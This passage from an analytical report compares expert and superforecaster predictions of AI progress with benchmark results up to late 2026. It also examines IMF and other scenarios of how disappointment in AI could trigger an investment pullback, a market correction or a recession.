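Respondents saw a chart of past growth while they made their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues suggest this may have anchored them to historical rates. A forecaster who ignored past growth would probably do worse, but the chart may have discouraged forecasts far outside the range it showed.

Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in their analysis so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance, although some experts forecast much more. The cap is a sensible precaution against typing errors and careless answers, but it also removes part of the range where capability would matter most, as the calculation with 15% growth shows.

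The researchers also had to exclude respondents whose answers were inconsistent. For example, someone who sees a large chance of rapid progress and expects it to bring very fast growth cannot consistently give a narrow unconditional range around 2.5%. For growth in 2025–2029, they excluded 7% of the economists, 22% of the AI experts and 38% of the public. Some of these people may have been careless, or the bell curves may have fitted their views badly. But the test is most likely to exclude people who take rapid progress seriously and expect it to raise growth a lot, so it may make capability look less important. This is a minor concern for the economists and a larger one for the other groups.

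### A second panel in February 2026

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, included a shorter version of the same questions. Karger and colleagues compare the two sets of answers:

| Median answer from economists | Main survey | February 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 39.9% | 25% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
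| Growth in 2025–2029, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2025–2029 with rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2045–2049, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2045–2049 with rapid progress | 3.5% | 4.0% |

AI experts on the panel also gave rapid progress a higher probability, 23% compared with 15% in the main survey. Karger and colleagues treat this as early evidence that people may now expect faster progress. The panel answered over three weeks in February and early March, months after many people in the main survey. But the organisers recruited the panel separately and in a different way, so the comparison cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

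Economists on the panel thought rapid progress twice as likely yet gave the same growth forecast for 2025–2029, as one would expect if they think rapid progress adds little to growth. The main survey's median forecasts were 3.3% growth under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress therefore raises expected growth by 0.1 × (3.3 − 2.0), or 0.13 points, which is easily lost when people round their answers. If they expected rapid progress to bring 15% growth, the same change in probability would have raised their expected growth by 1.3 points.

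## How AI progress has compared with the forecasts

Nobody can score the economists' three scenarios until the end of 2030, but the target dates of some earlier forecasts of AI capability have already passed. Forecasters have underestimated AI more often than overestimated it, and their largest underestimates have been in mathematics.

### Forecasts from 2022

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of explosive growth at 2.5% also included questions about the near future. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the average probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

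| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all four mistakes, so the four are not independent. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so the mistakes don't reflect a general pessimism about technology.

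Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

People's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so the tournament gives little guidance on whose forecasts for 2050 to believe.

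### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 2025 results with predictions from 421 people. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
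| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had shown them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only a small part of the error. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it rose about 4.8-fold.

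Even a group with very high expectations of AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. This is some evidence against the common view that AI impresses people faster than it becomes useful to them. Revenue is still a poor measure of economic effect, because a company can pay for AI for a year before learning whether it saves anything.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the 2025 results about equally well. Someone can forecast next year's test scores accurately and still be wrong about what those scores imply for the 2030s.

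### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many experts with low forecasts thought solving one would require conceptual breakthroughs beyond current AI.

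In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

The 10% probably understates what the experts thought AI could do. Some gave low figures because the prize's rules require at least two years of checking after publication before official recognition. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's proof may not count there, because the question requires an AI working independently and he guided his system's approach.

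Forecasts about software went out of date even faster. In April 2026, METR estimated that the longest software task any system could complete 80% of the time would take a human 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR says that their January prediction for the 50% success rate looked clearly too low by early March.

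Some people expected AI to progress faster than it has. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) notes that leaders of the main AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In late 2026, the best systems still fail at most of the freelance projects researchers give them. FutureSearch reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters with short timelines, pushed back their predicted dates for AGI during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

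### What the current measures show

Between March 2024 and February 2026, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate grew 180-fold, to 12 hours, doubling roughly every three months. The Government Office for Science, which reports these figures, also cites research that found a doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown only about tenfold over the same period. Progress may have sped up, or the measure may be less reliable for long tasks. The choice between these rates greatly changes any forecast for 2030.

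The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work than METR's tasks, which are mostly software problems with clear answers. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

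What a 41.3% success rate is worth depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, and a client tries AI first and hires the professional only if the AI fails. If a failed attempt has no value and a reviewer always notices it, the client saves money when

cost of AI + cost of review < 0.413 × $500 = $207

At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the limit on review spending was $12.50, which would pay for almost no review. AI that fails at most projects can therefore already be worth using, but only where review is cheap.

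The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress at that rate. The index can show when AI progress speeds up or slows down. Economists can't use it to measure how many more tasks AI can do or how much money it saves, because a point on the scale doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of either.

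In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures seem to conflict with an announcement two months earlier. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that OpenAI's agents could handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but everyday research includes many tasks that are not well defined. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were also running 3.1 days of agent work for every day they worked themselves, though this ratio measures how much they use the agents and is only weak evidence of how much the agents achieve.

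OpenAI's data suggest that test results overstate what AI can do in real work. In February, the best system could complete 12-hour test tasks half the time. In October, OpenAI's agents, which were presumably stronger, completed slightly fewer than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. On that rough comparison, the tests overstate the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of three to six. The true factor could be larger, since researchers probably give agents tasks they think the agents can do.

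Part of the difference comes from how AI fails. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. Short tests with clear answers give them few chances to fail this way. Tests also lose their value quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that AI often reaches the top of a leading test within two years of the test's release, and that test questions have leaked into training data.

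### How this compares with the economists' scenarios

The table compares the main thresholds in the economists' survey with the evidence from 2026.

| Area | Slow scenario | Moderate scenario | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Appears met | Not shown | Not met |
| Research | Appears met | Partly met, in mathematics | A few results in mathematics |
| Novels and running a business | No threshold compared | No matching measure | No matching measure |
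| Robots | No matching measure | No matching measure | No matching measure |

In programming, the slow scenario requires AI to do about half of the freelance jobs that take a day, and METR's 12-hour figure exceeds that. The moderate scenario requires almost all jobs of up to five days, or about 40 hours of work. The 80% figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes would reach 40 hours around July 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubled every three. Both dates are well before the end of 2030, though an 80% success rate is short of "almost all".

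Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete some easily checked software tasks that would take a person years, succeeding half the time. Computers can also check answers in mathematics. The Riemann proof resembles the accelerated research in the rapid scenario, but chemists still have to wait for their experiments.

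The measures above all test work done on a computer, so they provide no evidence about robots. The physical thresholds are demanding, and even the moderate scenario requires robots to wash dishes as quickly as people. Because physical tasks can hold back growth, the lack of evidence about robots is the most important gap.

Karger and colleagues required AI to match people's cost and reliability, and none of these measures shows that it does. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That may be good value for an AI company but far too expensive for an accountant's office. Prices may fall, but a forecaster who assumes AI can deliver today's best results for no more than today's human wages is assuming that they will.

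The slow scenario would describe programming and mathematics well in 2030 only if AI stopped improving in those fields almost immediately. But the panel that settles the question will choose the best overall description, so it could still choose "slow" or "moderate" if robots are weak, even if AI is far ahead in other areas.

### Official scenarios for 2030

In the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio and colleagues say AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They add that current trends are consistent with continued improvement.

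The British government's range starts higher. Government Office for Science describes three paths:

- If progress slows, AI still writes nearly all code and completes some tasks that would take an experienced person days. It remains weak at open-ended work.
- If progress continues, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects of a month or longer.
- If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time.

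Even the slowest British scenario includes better programming than the economists' slow scenario, but its robots are worse and do only repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories. In the middle British scenario, robots are still uncommon outside industry. Although both sets of scenarios have three levels and similar names, the survey's probabilities can't be applied to the British scenarios because the two sets describe different capabilities.

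When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, it stopped treating AI capability as uncertain. It chose three scenarios that all assume advanced AI, and asked how the health service would use and govern it. This is a sensible way to find out whether hospitals are ready, but it cannot test a plan that depends on AI arriving on time.

### Expert timelines

The June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person, so a system could qualify as AGI and still be too expensive for most employers to use. Such a system would fail the cost test in the economists' survey.

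The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it is earlier than the unconditional median. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% gives an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they show that a reader who overlooks the condition could easily misstate the median by seven years.

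Wording can change the answer by much more. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Different ways of asking about the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, so a change of that size is weak evidence unless the question stayed the same.

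LEAP repeated one question in the same form, asking how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, but the second survey ended in May, before most of the results described above.

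People who follow AI closely have also revised their forecasts by different amounts. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts only slightly earlier. Redwood Research raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

### How much uncertainty remains

The results of 2026 make slow progress less likely, but they do much less to distinguish moderate from rapid progress. An example shows why this may leave economic forecasts as uncertain as before. It starts with the economists' average probabilities for the three scenarios and assumes that the evidence from 2026 is twice as likely under moderate progress, and three times as likely under rapid progress, as under slow progress. These ratios are invented but not extreme.

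| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 22% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 54% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 24% |
| Expected growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Variance between scenarios | 0.190 | 0.195 |

The growth figures use the economists' median forecasts for each scenario. Uncertainty about which scenario will occur contributes almost exactly as much variance as before, because some of the probability removed from one end of the range moves to the other.

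For someone who expects rapid progress to bring 15% growth, the same evidence raises expected growth from 4.1% to 5.4%. It also makes the forecast less certain, with the standard deviation between scenarios rising from 4.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

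## What happens to the economy if AI disappoints

Most models of AI and growth leave out what happens when investors are disappointed. In Epoch AI's GATE, automation always succeeds eventually, and the model behind Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 has no recessions. But companies are already spending heavily on chips and data centres because they expect AI to become more capable and more profitable, and share prices reflect the same expectation. If AI falls short, the economy loses much of that spending and stock market wealth, as well as the expected productivity gains.

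A low forecast of AI's benefits may imply a downturn. Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by 1% to 1.5% over a decade. If he is right and investors expect far more, growth is unlikely simply to continue slightly above its old rate, because investment and share prices would probably fall first.

### How expectations start a boom

According to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), AI is likely to raise growth mainly through investment at first and through productivity later. Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), makes the same distinction in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), describing AI as a boost to demand now that could become a boost to supply, meaning what the economy can produce.

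Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier developed the modern theory of how news about future productivity affects the economy. In *An Exploration into Pigou's Theory of Cycles* (2004), they showed that good news can start a boom before productivity rises, because firms build the capacity they expect to need. If the news is wrong, firms have too much capacity and stop investing, so a recession can follow even though technology has not got worse. In *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations* (2006), they estimated that such news explains about half of American business cycle fluctuations. Other economists dispute this. In the textbook growth model, people who learn that they will be richer work less and save less, so good news should reduce investment at first.

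The AI boom fits Beaudry and Portier's account fairly well, since developers must buy the chips before they can have the capability.

Share prices can fall a long way before anyone knows whether AI has failed. Suppose a company will be worth $300 billion if AI succeeds and $100 billion if it does not. If investors put the chance of success at 60%, the company is worth $220 billion. If they lower that chance to 38%, its value falls by 20%, to $176 billion. The company's owners are then poorer and lenders have less reason to finance its next data centre, even though AI could still succeed.

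### The IMF's three scenarios

Adrian and Gourinchas reported in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (January 2026) that American investment in information technology had reached its highest share of output since 2001. According to PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*, the IMF warned the same day that lower expectations of AI's productivity could reduce investment and cause markets to fall abruptly.

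In October, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) compared scenarios by their effect on GDP. In its baseline, the world economy grows by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. This baseline already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The AI scenarios describe what happens if events turn out better or worse than the baseline.

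The figures below come from 葛 (2026), in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview with Deniz Igan of the IMF's research department.

| | Strong payoff | Supply bottlenecks | Market correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI spreads faster and raises global TFP by 0.8% within ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five | Companies spend as much money, but Asian suppliers cannot keep up, so hardware prices jump and productivity gains come later | Productivity gains do not arrive as expected, investors lower their estimates of technology profits, US shares fall 20% and credit tightens |
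| Global GDP, compared with the baseline | +0.6% by 2029, nearly +1% in the long run | +0.2% by 2029 | −1.1% by 2028 |
| Other effects | Inflation stays moderate | US inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028 and the Federal Reserve's interest rate about 0.7 points higher | GDP is 1.8% lower in the US and 1.7% lower in Asia by 2028 |

In the bottleneck scenario, AI works but arrives late. Companies compete for too few chips, so part of their spending goes on higher prices instead of more computing power. The delay therefore causes inflation and higher interest rates, though it would do little harm in a model of long-run growth.

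In the correction, companies cancel investment, and shareholders who have lost money spend less. The Asian economies that make the hardware lose exports. Igan adds that trouble in the stock market could spread to government bonds and hurt countries that never benefited from the boom.

A rough calculation with assumed figures shows how much lost wealth could contribute. If American households own shares worth one and a half times GDP and spend three cents less for every dollar they lose, a 20% fall in share prices reduces their spending by 0.9% of GDP (1.5 × 0.20 × 0.03). That is half of the IMF's 1.8% loss, without counting any cuts in investment, such as cancelled data centres. The effect on GDP would be smaller than 0.9%, though, because some of the lost spending would have gone on imports.

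Press reports describe the global loss in two ways. 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) puts it at 1.1% of GDP by 2028. 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The first figure measures how far GDP falls below its baseline, which can build up over several years, while the second measures the drop in a single year's growth. If GDP were on its baseline in 2027, losing 1.3 points of growth in 2028 would leave it about 1.3% below the baseline, slightly more than the first figure. Adding the two figures together would count the same loss twice.

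### A narrow range of outcomes

The IMF's good scenario is modest by the standards of the AI debate. Its gain in total factor productivity, 0.8% over ten years, is close to the 0.71% that Acemoglu calculated for the United States. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, American GDP is 1.6% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI.

Georgieva writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would make the world economy about 5% larger. That is roughly five times the long-run gain in the strong-payoff scenario, the best of the three. The comparison is not exact, because the IMF measures gains against a baseline that may already include some benefit from AI. But unless the baseline includes most of Georgieva's 5%, her figure describes a considerably better outcome than the strong-payoff scenario.

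In the IMF's figures, disappointment also appears to affect GDP more than success does. Global GDP falls by 1.1% in the correction but rises by only 0.6% with a strong payoff. The loss comes within about two years because investors can sell shares and cancel projects quickly, while firms take much longer to learn to use AI well. A forecast that stops in 2029 therefore includes most of the loss from failure but only part of the gain from success.

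The IMF stresses that the scenarios are not forecasts and does not indicate which is most likely. Without probabilities, a reader cannot tell whether AI raises or lowers expected GDP relative to the baseline. Suppose the three scenarios were the only possibilities. With weights of 50% on the payoff, 30% on bottlenecks and 20% on the correction, global GDP at the end of the decade would be about 0.14% higher on average:

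0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.14

With weights of 35%, 30% and 35%, it would be 0.12% lower. These sums are only approximate because they combine effects from 2028 and 2029. Both sets of weights seem reasonable, but they give answers with opposite signs.

### Weak profits with working AI

凤凰网 reports that the correction scenario could begin because AI falls short of expectations or because AI companies earn far less than investors expect. Share prices and investment fall in both cases, so the scenario can treat the two as one event over two or three years, but their consequences after that are very different.

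Competition can destroy profits even when the technology works. Suppose an AI service costs $40 to run. The table shows who gains from each use.

| | Value to the customer | Price | Developer's profit | Customer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works, one dominant seller | $100 | $90 | $50 | $10 | $60 |
| AI works, many competing sellers | $100 | $45 | $5 | $55 | $60 |
| AI falls short | $45 | $45 | $5 | $0 | $5 |

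An investor who paid for a profit of $50 loses as much in the second row as in the third, but the economy as a whole does as well in the second row as in the first. Years of faster productivity growth could therefore follow a crash caused by competition, but not one caused by weak AI.

Economists cannot tell from profits alone which of these has happened. They would have to look at customers, for example at whether customers buy more as prices fall and whether they produce more with the same staff. Falling revenue is ambiguous too, because a price war can reduce revenue while use is still growing.

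If weak profits also slow technical progress, the economy keeps the benefits of the AI it already has but waits longer for anything better.

A crash could also start because AI is too capable. Georgieva lists cyberattacks and disturbing incidents involving the most advanced models among the events that could damage confidence. A model that could break into a bank's systems would be highly capable by most measures, but it might still make investors sell. The probability of a market correction is therefore a poor proxy for the probability that AI capabilities fail to materialise.

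### How much spending is at stake

凤凰网 also reports that the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That is about $1.4 trillion a year, or 3.6% of GDP, a larger share than the country spent building its railways, its electricity grid or the internet.

To earn 10% a year on $10 trillion, investors would need annual profits of $1 trillion, or about 2.5% of the annual GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply. That is about twice what Acemoglu expects AI to add to GDP. This suggests that investors expect much more from AI than he does, although both could be right, because AI companies also earn money abroad and can take sales from other firms without raising GDP.

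AI spending already affects growth figures. The BIS's *Progress and peril* reports that investment, driven by the large cloud companies, became an important reason American growth exceeded expectations. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the IMF's slightly better forecast in October largely to AI investment, with the biggest benefits going to hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

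Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. If AI spending rises from 2.6% to 3.6% of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to demand, but almost nothing further if it then stays at 3.6%. Growth could therefore slow noticeably even if AI met every expectation and nobody cancelled any planned investment.

A cut in spending would do more damage. For example, if companies halved the spending that Van Nieuwerburgh expects, demand would fall by 1.8% of GDP. The IMF's figure is also 1.8%, but this is a coincidence, because the IMF does not assume that spending halves and also allows for lost wealth and tighter credit.

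The effect on American GDP would be smaller, because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company cancels an order for Taiwanese chips, the lost output is mostly Taiwan's. The next table shows how many percentage points the cut would take off annual American growth, depending on how much of the spending goes to imports and how quickly companies make the cut.

| Share spent on imports | Cut made in one year | Cut spread over three years |
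|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Half | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Three-quarters | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Laid-off builders and shareholders who lost money would also spend less. The table leaves this out, so the true effect could be larger, though lower interest rates could offset some of it.

Borrowing makes a sudden cut in AI investment more likely. Georgieva reports that the large cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, those rated relatively safe, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She also describes circular deals, in which these companies invest in AI developers that then buy computing capacity from them. If a developer's revenue disappoints, the cloud company loses a customer and part of its investment at the same time.

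The largest cloud companies entered this boom with plenty of cash, according to an executive at the credit rating agency Moody's cited by 凤凰网. That would help Microsoft or Google get through a bad year, but it does much less for the smaller data-centre firms that depend on them.

### Disagreement about a recession

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a private forecasting firm, argues that a retreat in AI investment would slow American growth but is unlikely to cause a recession if demand for AI services holds up (November 2026 analysis, summarised in EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). Data centres take a long time to build, so companies would probably finish the ones they had started. They import much of the equipment, and technology firms have hired few people during the boom, so they have few recent hires to lay off.

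His colleague Neil Shearing estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off American GDP growth, with Taiwan and Korea more exposed. In the illustration above, halving spending has that effect if half of the spending goes on imports and companies spread the cut over three years. Shearing also points out that American factories made more of the equipment during the dot-com boom than they do now, and that heavily indebted banks were more central to the housing crisis of the 2000s.

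Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and decline in 2028.

This argument is weakest in assuming that demand holds up. Demand would probably hold up if developers had simply built too much, or if lenders became nervous. If AI turned out to be too unreliable for most work, customers would stop buying, and developers would have less reason to finish half-built data centres. The forecast therefore offers reassurance about an investment slowdown but little about a failure of capability. Brown himself names falling share prices and tighter financing as risks.

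Even the IMF's correction would not necessarily make American output fall over a full year. The IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3% in 2027. If growth were otherwise the same in 2028 and the whole 1.8% loss came that year, the economy would still grow by about 0.5%. Output could fall for a few months that year, and economists might call that a recession. If the loss were spread over two years, growth would be about 1.4% in each.

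The macroeconomists in a December 2026 survey by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School seem more worried. They named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), though their most common answer for when that recession would start was 2029 or later.

This conflicts with Capital Economics less than it seems to, because the survey asked what would cause a recession if one happened, while Capital Economics asked whether a fall in AI investment would cause one. For example, if there is a 20% chance that AI spending collapses in the next few years and a 40% chance that such a collapse leads to a recession, AI brings an 8% chance of a recession. If an oil shock, a banking crisis and a policy mistake each bring a 5% chance, AI is the most likely single cause, even though most collapses in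 AI spending would not lead to a recession.

The survey's categories also overlap. Econbrowser notes that a collapse in AI spending is hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500. It also reports that the large cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, and questions whether financial conditions will allow it. Higher borrowing costs could therefore end the boom even without bad news about AI.

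In *全球经济何以如此有韧性*, Nouriel Roubini (2026), an economist known for his warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, sees signs of a bubble. He expects that if it burst, consumers would spend less, borrowers would run into trouble and investors would lose confidence. He still treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but damaging outcome, and thinks it more likely that growth will pick up in 2027.
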